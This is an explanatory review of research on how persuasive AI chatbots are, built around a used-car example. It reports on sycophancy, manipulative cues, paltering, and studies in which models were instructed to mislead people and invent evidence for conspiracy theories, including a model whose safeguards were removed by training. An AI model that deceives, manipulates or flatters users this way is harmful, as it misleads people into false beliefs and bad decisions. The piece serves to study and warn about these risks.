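# The risks of arguing with a powerful AI system: persuasion, manipulation and escalation

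## What can go wrong in an argument with an AI besides losing it?

People ask AI chatbots for information and practical advice, and sometimes dispute the answers. Research on these disputes has concentrated on persuasion, which in this field means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. The usual fear is that the AI will win the argument. Whether the person is harmed is a separate question, as a small dispute over the price of a car shows.

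### Four ways a dispute can end

Suppose a buyer asks a chatbot about a used car on offer for €14,500, and the chatbot puts its fair value at €12,500. The buyer, who has been looking at similar cars for weeks, doubts the figure and argues. If the figure is right, the buyer saves €2,000 by yielding and overpays by holding out. The chatbot may even switch to the buyer's view out of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) documents that casual, assertive pushback makes models switch answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. If the figure is wrong, a buyer who yields passes up a fairly priced car, while one who points out that the car has a new engine may get the chatbot to revise its estimate, leaving both with a better one.

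*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) adopts a scheme from earlier work that names these outcomes. A person who drops a correct answer for the AI's wrong one over-relies on the AI, and a person who keeps a wrong answer against correct advice shows incorrect self-reliance. The good outcomes are correct AI reliance and correct self-reliance. The scheme classifies responses to a single piece of advice, so it has no category for arguments in which the AI changes its own answer partway through.

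A person arguing with an AI can switch to the right answer, switch to a wrong one, keep the right answer or keep a wrong one, and transcripts contain all four outcomes. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025), medical students discussed exam questions with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. One student, who was unsure and wrong, challenged the model. It conceded the point but kept its answer, which was right, and the student adopted it. Another student was right when the model was wrong, but gave up the correct answer and became more confident in the mistake. In a third conversation, the student cited a rule about prescribing for children, and the model corrected itself. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) includes an example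 of the fourth outcome, in which a person kept a wrong answer after reading a correct explanation. Scoring these arguments as contests would count correcting one student and misleading another as the same win for the AI.

People can also go wrong by overriding an AI that is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people to judge car prices in 16 listings each, after showing them a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The listings were chosen so that the verdict was right exactly three-quarters of the time. Participants followed a correct verdict in about 54% of all trials and a wrong one in about 15%. They overrode a wrong verdict in 9.7% of trials and a correct one in 20.8%, so overriding the AI was a mistake about twice as often as it was a success. Overall, they were right in about 64% of trials, eleven percentage points lower than if they had always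 agreed with the AI. However, participants saw only a single verdict and could not argue with it, and the results would be different for an AI that was usually wrong.

An AI can win an argument without leaving the other person better informed. Jones and colleagues gave 123 psychology students a set of questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and had each student discuss five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the last conversation, the model always argued against the student's answer, and the study was designed so that the model's side was correct about half the time. The model won 79% of these disputes. The students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The researchers had chosen questions the students felt unsure about and estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance, so the 79% is weak evidence about firmly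 held views. The rise in confidence is more troubling, because the students' accuracy did not improve.

Sheffer and colleagues found the opposite with a similar kind of conversation. On the questions their students chose to discuss, the weaker partner (nearly always the student) went from 52.6% to 81.5% correct, and the stronger one from 76.8% to 82.7%. Those gains may be overstated because the students chose the questions. Still, the most likely reason for the contrast is that the model was answering exam questions as well as it could in this experiment, while in the other it had instructions to defend an assigned answer.

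A person's objection is weak evidence that the AI has made a mistake. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, examined logs of real chatbot conversations. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back when the AI had challenged their position, compared with 8.2% when it had endorsed it. Whether the AI was right made less difference. After a challenge, 19% pushed back when the AI's position was correct and 24% when it was incorrect. The study was small and observational, and another AI model labelled the data, so the exact rates deserve little weight. Still, the results suggest that people argue mainly because they have been contradicted.

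### Costs outside the verdict

Checking an AI's claims takes time. A buyer who looks up twenty comparable cars spends the evening on it even if the chatbot was right. Mishra and colleagues note that interfaces which make people think before accepting AI advice reduce over-reliance but require more effort. People limit how much of that effort they make. Sheffer's students discussed about 18 of their 50 questions on average, and tended to pick the ones they felt less sure of. That is sensible, but it leaves mistakes unexamined when students feel sure of their answers.

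Getting angry is also a risk. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which anger sometimes increased counter-argument, while guilt made people more likely to agree. An irritated buyer may therefore resist a figure that is sound.

Another risk is misplaced confidence in the AI's motives as well as its answers. Students in the Jones experiment who had met a consistently wrong advisor noticed that it was often wrong but could not tell why. On a seven-point scale, they rated honest error at 5.7 and deliberate instruction to mislead at 5.9, although the advisor had been instructed to give every one of those wrong answers.

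Some harm builds up over many conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites several studies in which products optimised for user engagement, such as some AI companions, fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. Someone who relies on a chatbot for company presumably finds it harder to tell the chatbot it is wrong.

And a changed belief may matter little until the person acts on it. The car buyer loses money only on signing. For this reason Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, followed their participants past the conversation. After talking with Google's Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, people could sign a petition and give up part of their bonus to a campaigning organisation. (The organisations were inventions, as the participants learned afterwards.)

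### Where the chatbot's side of the argument comes from

A chatbot's replies are written by a language model, an AI system trained on text. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict how passages continue, using hundreds of billions of words or more. It writes each reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything already in the conversation, including the user's last objection. Much of the training text was written to persuade. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, observe that a model can pick up argument, rhetoric and emotional appeals by learning to imitate that text.

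In a later stage of training, people rate or compare replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kind they prefer more likely. This rewards whatever the raters like, which includes accuracy where they can recognise it, but also a confident tone and compliments. El-Sayed and colleagues cite findings that such training can teach models false confidence and sycophancy. The same training may thus lead a model to state €12,500 with great confidence and then back down completely two messages later. Developers could also reward persuasion directly. Jones and Bergen mention clicks and agreement in conversation as signals that would be cheap to collect.

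A chatbot's operator also gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. In the Jones experiment, the system prompt assigned GPT-4.5 an answer to defend, with instructions to be as persuasive as possible and permission to make false statements. The students knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" who might not always be correct. A car dealer could write a milder prompt of the same sort, and the buyer would see an ordinary chat window.

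### Persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues divide persuasion by AI into rational persuasion and manipulation, a scheme that Akbulut's team built on. An AI's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade users' own decision-making. Researchers disagree about whether a language model can intend anything, as Jones and Bergen explain, but these definitions avoid that question because they concern outputs and their likely effects.

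The scheme also distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm comes from the influence itself. Manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their judgement, even if they end up with a true belief, so a buyer whom the chatbot frightens into accepting the correct price has suffered process harm but no outcome harm. Outcome harm comes from what follows, and even honest persuasion can cause it. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone whom good arguments convince to serve a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing about the child's allergy. A buyer who follows careful reasoning to a wrong price likewise suffers only outcome harm.

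Researchers can measure process harm by counting manipulative cues. Akbulut and colleagues had another AI model search the policy conversations for eight such cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the system prompt told the model being tested to use them, and in 8.8% when the prompt only gave it a side to argue and forbade deception. How often the cues appeared did not consistently predict how many people changed their minds, which is a good reason to treat the two kinds of harm separately.

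The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit, and it is hardest to draw when the facts are true but one-sided. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) built 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against, and had models summarise them for the person deciding. Each model did this twice, and the only change was that the second system prompt gave it an institutional goal, such as getting people to take up a financial product. Across 12 model set-ups, more than 98% of the facts on both sides still appeared. But in all 12, the favourable facts moved forward (by a statistically significant amount in 11) and the wording tilted towards the goal, in the way that "just $8,900" differs from "$8,900". These scores describe only the summaries, so they do not show how many readers would decide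 differently.

The dealer's chatbot might go further and answer the buyer's doubts with thirty true statements, all in the car's favour. Read literally, the definition counts this reply as rational persuasion, because each statement is a relevant fact. Yet El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of AI persuasion, in a group they rank as an intermediate risk. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) defines it as presenting only the facts that support one story while omitting contrary information that is readily available. *RCMN* (2026), a scheme for classifying misleading messages, offers a more useful test. It measures how far the interpretation a message encourages is from the one the evidence warrants, whether or not each statement is true. By that test, the reply is misleading if the gearbox is failing and the chatbot doesn't mention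 it.

What the buyer knows about the speaker also matters. People routinely discount a salesman's claims, but they can't do the same for a chatbot whose instructions they have never seen. Disclosing the instructions would help, though perhaps not enough, since some philosophers argue that manipulation need not be covert. The number of claims is another difficulty, because the buyer could check any one of the thirty but probably not all of them. Even checking every claim would not tell the buyer about the gearbox.

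### How researchers measure persuasion

In the standard experiment, participants state their attitude, usually as a number from 0 to 100, talk with an AI whose system prompt assigns it a side, and then state their attitude again. Researchers compare the change with that in a control group, which has a neutral conversation or none, because people's answers drift anyway when they are asked the same thing twice. Akbulut and colleagues ran this design with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Their control group read flip cards that were also one-sided, so their results show what a conversation adds to slanted reading material, which is a stricter comparison than one with no information.

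Studies usually report results in percentage points (pp), where 1 pp is one point on the 0 to 100 scale. If the average attitude moves from 50 to 62 among people who talked to the AI and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the effect is 10 pp. Jones and colleagues give about that figure as typical of comparable studies. The average would be the same if everyone moved ten points or if a fifth of the participants moved fifty and the rest stayed put, so 10 pp does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. To compare different scales, some studies divide the shift by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. With an SD of 25 points, 10 pp is 0.4 SD.

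Counting people who cross the midpoint does not measure how far they moved. Akbulut's team recorded a "flip" when a participant moved from one side of 50 to the side the AI was arguing for, so a move from 48 to 52 counts but a move from 5 to 45 does not.

None of these measures whether the new attitude is more accurate than the old one. A policy question may have no agreed answer to check against, but when a question does have one, researchers can record accuracy as well as attitude. Jones and colleagues did so and found that their students, after moving 33 percentage points towards the AI's answer, were right no more often than before.

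## How persuasive are current AI systems in a live conversation?

A shift of ten points on a 0 to 100 scale is hard to judge without knowing what a person making the same case would have achieved. Early comparisons found AI and people about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025, with 17,422 participants. The AI was more persuasive by 0.02 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from no difference. But results varied considerably between the studies, and in most of them people read a single message and could not reply. Several used GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. In one of the few live contests, however, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, reported that the AI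 was more persuasive than people who had a cash incentive to persuade.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, interprets the research since then as showing AI steadily moving from parity to an advantage. The models improved, but the trend is partly due to researchers moving from testing single messages to testing conversations.

### Against champion debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding contest so far between AI and human persuaders. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. All four were preregistered, meaning that the plans were filed before any data were collected. Three of the experiments used the standard before-and-after design to measure attitudes to ten British policy positions. Participants talked with either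 an AI system or a person logged in at the same time, and did not learn which. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and six turns, each consisting of one message from the participant and the reply to it. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political.

The study tested six AI models from four companies, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and xAI's Grok 4.20. The researchers first recruited ordinary online workers as human persuaders, then looked for stronger opponents. They held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four former world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of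 up to £1,000. Finally, the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. Half of the canvassers had held about 10,000 or more canvassing conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they achieved (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
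| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved people by about 13 percentage points. The debaters moved people nearly twice as far as the random workers did, so skill matters, but less far than the AI did.

An average could hide a few very persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. The most persuasive person, a debater who had returned for coaching, had an estimated effect of 9.9 pp, four points less than the AI's. The AI was more persuasive than people on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 pp against 7.0).

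Some of the rules helped the AI. All the conversations were typed, while canvassers presumably have most of their experience in speech. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. These restrictions kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but they also slowed down people who might otherwise have used notes. The persuaders and participants were strangers, and the researchers accept that friends, family doctors, experienced salespeople or politicians might do better than any of the groups they tested. The participants had also signed up for paid surveys, and many came back for several sessions, although the AI was still more persuasive than the humans in participants' first sessions.

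Payment also secured people's attention, which persuaders normally have to win for themselves. Simon (2026) points out in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is even harder.

### Why the AI won

The most obvious difference was the amount of text. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Over six turns, that comes to about 1,760 words from the AI and 320 from a debater.

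To test whether the debaters had simply been using the wrong approach, Hackenburg and colleagues brought 43 of them back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and go through their old transcripts to see how far each conversation had moved the other person. They could also ask what the AI would have written in their place at any point in a transcript. After the coaching, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 pp, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead over them was 6.0 pp in their original experiment (the 4.6 in the table compares them with the AI's average over three experiments) and 4.1 pp after the coaching.

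The researchers then instructed the AI to write messages about as long as the debaters' and delayed each one by about a minute and a half. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 percentage points and a margin of error of less than two points. Shorter conversations don't explain the loss, because the restricted AI's conversations lasted as many turns as the unrestricted version's.

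This is good evidence that the AI's lead depended on the length and speed of its replies, because participants were randomly assigned to a version of the AI. It can't show which of the two mattered, or what made the long replies persuasive.

The researchers measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a speaker makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims, and the handicapped AI, which was slower and terser, made about 12. Participants' ratings were consistent with this difference. Their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned were each about 12 points out of 100 lower for the handicapped AI. Their ratings of how well it had understood them were about seven points lower, but they found it more like a human being.

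Across the whole contest, persuaders who made more claims also tended to be more persuasive. In 13 conditions (the various human groups and AI models in the first two experiments), differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average effect. This figure applies to averages over many conversations, so it does not mean that claims explain 89% of why any one person changed their mind. The analysis also used a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, and persuaders who made more claims usually wrote more as well. When the researchers included both in the same analysis, the number of claims was more closely linked to persuasion than the number of words.

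Some of the results also fit the explanation less well than one would expect from the 89%. The coached debaters made 54% more claims, an increase of 1.6 per conversation, which implies that they went from about three to between four and five. The handicapped AI made about 12, so it should have won if only the number of claims mattered, but it tied with them. Perhaps people get more out of each claim than the AI does, or perhaps long replies help in some other way. The researchers suggest that fast, long messages may leave the reader less chance to think of counter-arguments.

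Even if the claims are what persuade people, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular reader. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to the person being persuaded, who learns something useful by finding the one relevant fact among 37 but not by being impressed by the length of the list.

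### What makes one model more persuasive than another

The idea that claims matter came from an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. They varied the AI rather than comparing it with people. They first checked whether conversation itself adds to persuasion, and found that talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the figure was 52%.

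Bigger models were modestly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of 1.6 percentage points. How a company finished training a model could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, though the researchers assumed the two were the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which were both probably much larger.

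The team also trained models to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round made no reliable difference. The researchers got better results by using 56,283 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far a reply would move someone. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 pp for two models whose weights anyone can download. A version of Meta's Llama small enough for a laptop went from about 6 pp to 9 pp, level with the older GPT-4o, so a persuasive chatbot evidently doesn't require a large company's resources. The big commercial models gained only about 0.6 pp, possibly because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter much.

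The model's instructions also made a difference. The researchers tried eight, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", which relies on listening and sharing experiences. An instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most effective, moving people by 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the simple instruction. Conditions in which the model made more claims were again more persuasive, by about 0.3 pp per extra claim. The AI in the contest with the debaters was also instructed to supply facts, whereas its human opponents argued as they liked.

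Tailoring the argument to the individual, a long-standing worry, added only 0.4 percentage points on average and never more than 1. The models were given only a participant's starting opinion, a few sentences explaining it and, in some versions, nine personal details such as age and political party. A chatbot with a year of someone's conversations in its memory would have far more information, and these experiments did not test how much that would help it persuade them.

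### Newer models and a complication

Other researchers have also found sizeable effects. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an ordinary single conversation moved people 0.36 SD against their initial view. The title refers to a very different test, in everyday use. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) give a more detailed comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested seven models with 19,145 participants on two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants.

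The percentage points here measure how many more people took the AI's side than in a control group, not how far opinions moved along a scale. On immigration, talking to an AI raised support by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for watching a campaign video of under a minute. On the minimum wage, the AI raised support by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The 5.9 is an adjusted figure from an earlier study, because a technical fault had replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The comparison is useful to a campaign deciding how to spend its money, but less useful for judging the AI's skill, because one group had a seven-turn conversation and the other watched a short video.

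The ranking of the models was fairly stable. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 18.7 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 with 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 with 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 with 11.8. The margins of error on those combined figures are wide, but the order was the same on each issue. Claude also came first in an August round with older models. The models almost never declined to argue for their side. In the November round, the researchers found one conversation in which Claude did so and set out both sides instead.

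Chen and colleagues compared a plain instruction to persuade with an instruction from the 2025 experiments to supply facts and evidence. Overall, asking for facts and evidence made no difference. It seemed to help Claude and Grok slightly, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller drop in August, so GPT-5's drop was probably not due to chance.

They then had another model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive techniques. How prominently the AI cited sources and numbers had no connection with how much people changed their views. Urging them to act, for example by phoning a state representative, had the strongest connection. But an AI is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already being persuaded, and more likely to argue with someone who isn't, so neither result is strong evidence about cause. Rating how prominently an AI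 cites sources is also different from counting its claims. The study does undermine the idea that telling a model to use more facts will reliably make it more persuasive. None of this affects the finding that the AI loses its lead when it has to write as briefly and slowly as a person.

All these figures describe models that developers have since replaced. The contest with the debaters and canvassers finished collecting data in May 2026. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, complains that it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive AI systems are now, or were even three months ago, and that persuasion is much less well understood than, for example, AI's mathematical ability. The 2025 results suggest that newer models would gain a point or two if only their size had changed, but two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than that after a change in training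 that had no announced connection with persuasion.

### True claims and false ones

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims. Its verdicts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. The instruction to supply facts and evidence lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. The newer GPT-4o was also about 12 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version.

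The team then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. Such an AI would shift people's views by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with roughly one in an average conversation.

False claims do not seem to be what makes the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more convincing, though this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 points. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims gave no advantage beyond adding to the total number of claims. It is more likely that models make false claims because they run short of good facts when pressed for more and more of them.

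Falsehoods don't put people off either. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). False claims were also as closely linked as true ones to participants feeling they had learned a lot. A car buyer who hears thirty claims about a car, ten of them false, may well leave the conversation feeling well informed.

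The accuracy of the conversation depends mainly on the AI and whoever instructs it. Some models in the contest were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. People with bad intentions can exploit this. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models permitted to lie can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories.

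### Donations and signatures

People can change a survey rating without giving anything up, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

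Participants who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group. Those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the increase. More of them donated, and those who donated gave more. The result is striking because the canvassers were professionals who knew the cause, but the sum was small and participants had only just received the money from the researchers, so persuading people to set up a monthly direct debit would be a harder test.

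Talking to an AI model can also make people more likely to sign a petition. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked to AI models about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

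Surprisingly, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation across models and strategies between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for producing signatures, increasing signing by 16.2 percentage points. The most effective strategy for producing signatures let the model mix all the techniques, and increased signing by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act also did well, as did asking for a small commitment before a larger one. The strategies differed so little in the number of signatures they produced that a weak correlation would have been hard to detect. But another sign that the two effects were distinct is that attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from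 people who already did.

That limits what the claim-density explanation can account for. Many facts may help an AI win over an opponent, but someone who already agrees needs a reason to act today. The charity experiment is consistent with this, since Claude was instructed to talk about the effect of a donation, not to argue about child poverty in general. A person can therefore be at risk of a rash decision even in a conversation without any disagreement.

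### How long the effect lasts

Most of the change fades. In the 2025 project, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. In September 2026, a follow-up to the contest with experts had 2,782 participants rate the same positions again, between five and ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was too small to tell apart from zero.

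The AI thus kept a lead of 1.5 percentage points, though on a much smaller scale. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and the margin of error for the AI's remaining effect extends down to just 0.4 percentage points. Even so, the result helps address an old doubt about such experiments, that participants may simply say what they think the researchers want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that such politeness would be unlikely to last for months.

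By contrast, when participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither those who had talked to Claude nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group. But the first donation had still gone to the charity. A petition signature or a signed contract for a car would also outlast the opinion that produced it.

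## Can an AI argue people into false beliefs and bad decisions?

In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, participants could barely tell which partners had made things up. An AI might therefore argue as persuasively for a falsehood as for the truth. The truth may still have some advantage, because it usually has better evidence behind it and people do respond to the strength of an argument. But an AI that is free to invent evidence can always produce more to support a false claim.

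In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models with permission to lie can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. They released three experiments in January 2026 and added a fourth in a July revision, bringing the total to 3,996 American adults.

### The same AI on both sides

Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 then talked to an AI, which was told to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false. In three of the four experiments, the AI was also allowed to invent evidence. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and usually sent it four or five messages.

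The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed by further training. Belief rose by 13.7 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference between the sizes of these two shifts could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place. Belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9, so the safeguards made no measurable difference.

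One participant began with a rating of 49 for the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The AI mentioned classified documents and said independent laboratories had found barium and aluminium in the air. By the end, the participant's rating was 99, and they wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power.

These experiments had no neutral control group, but ordinary drift can't explain why the two groups in the first one moved about 26 points apart. A bigger limitation is that "conspiracy theory" is only a rough stand-in for "falsehood". One topic people chose was whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is a different kind of dispute from whether the moon landings happened.

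The averages also obscure the fact that large shifts towards the truth were more common than large shifts away from it. In the first experiment, 16% of the people the AI argued out of a theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those it argued into one. Misleading conversations more often produced a modest shift, leaving people thinking there might be some truth in the theory.

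Participants nevertheless thought better of the misleading AI. They rated its arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial. Their trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 among those who talked to the debunking AI. They saw the two as about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the misleading AI agreed with them while the debunking AI contradicted them. The fact that a conversation seems pleasant and informative is not evidence that the AI has been honest.

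The choice of unsure participants may partly explain why the truth had no advantage on average. Jones and colleagues pooled the disputes from their four experiments, including 677 with an AI, and found that the truth's advantage depended on how confident people were at the start. Among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, an AI arguing for the truth succeeded only about 1 percentage point more often than one arguing for a falsehood. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 points. The analysis was exploratory, and the AI conceded much more often when its assigned side was false, which may account for some of the gap. The result therefore doesn't show that confident people are good at spotting bad arguments.

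### Holding the AI to the facts

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. This didn't make the model any less persuasive when it argued against conspiracy theories, but it weakened the case for them in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. Often it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, the model still raised belief, but only by 64% as much as the ordinary version had, which works out to a rise of between seven and eight points.

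An accuracy rule can't remove the whole effect because much of a misleading case may be true. Even the model with no safeguards made mostly accurate claims when it promoted a theory. About 27% of its supporting claims were rated false, compared with 12% when it argued against it. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The researchers call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, as the car dealer did with thirty true statements.

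The fourth experiment compared four newer models, which had their companies' usual safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to argue for the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so (%) | Change in belief (points) | Supporting claims that were false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | +23.2 | 40.7 |
| Grok 4 | 94 | +20.9 | 82.1 |
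| Gemini 3 Pro | 88 | +16.1 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | −14.0 | 3.6 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions to mislead people. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations and refused in another 15.6%, so people came away from these conversations believing the theory less. The other three models followed their instructions and had larger effects than GPT-4o. Claude made the fewest false claims of the three and Gemini the most, yet Claude changed people's beliefs more than Gemini did. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the earlier evidence that false claims are not especially persuasive. When these models argued against a theory instead, belief fell by 17.1 points with Claude, 18.5 with Grok and 25.3 with Gemini.

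The participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to publish it. On this measure, the truth did have an advantage. After an AI argued against a theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by less than nine points, which could be chance. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. That may protect their followers, but it helps less when someone decides alone whether to buy a car or stop taking a medicine.

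False beliefs planted this way were easy to remove. At the end of each experiment, the researchers told participants in the misleading condition that the AI might have fabricated information. Another AI, which had the transcript, then rebutted the false claims. Belief dropped by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, ending lower than it had started. But this correction came within minutes, included an admission of deception, and addressed the specific claims the person had just heard. Someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to have any of these advantages.

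### When the AI has the better case

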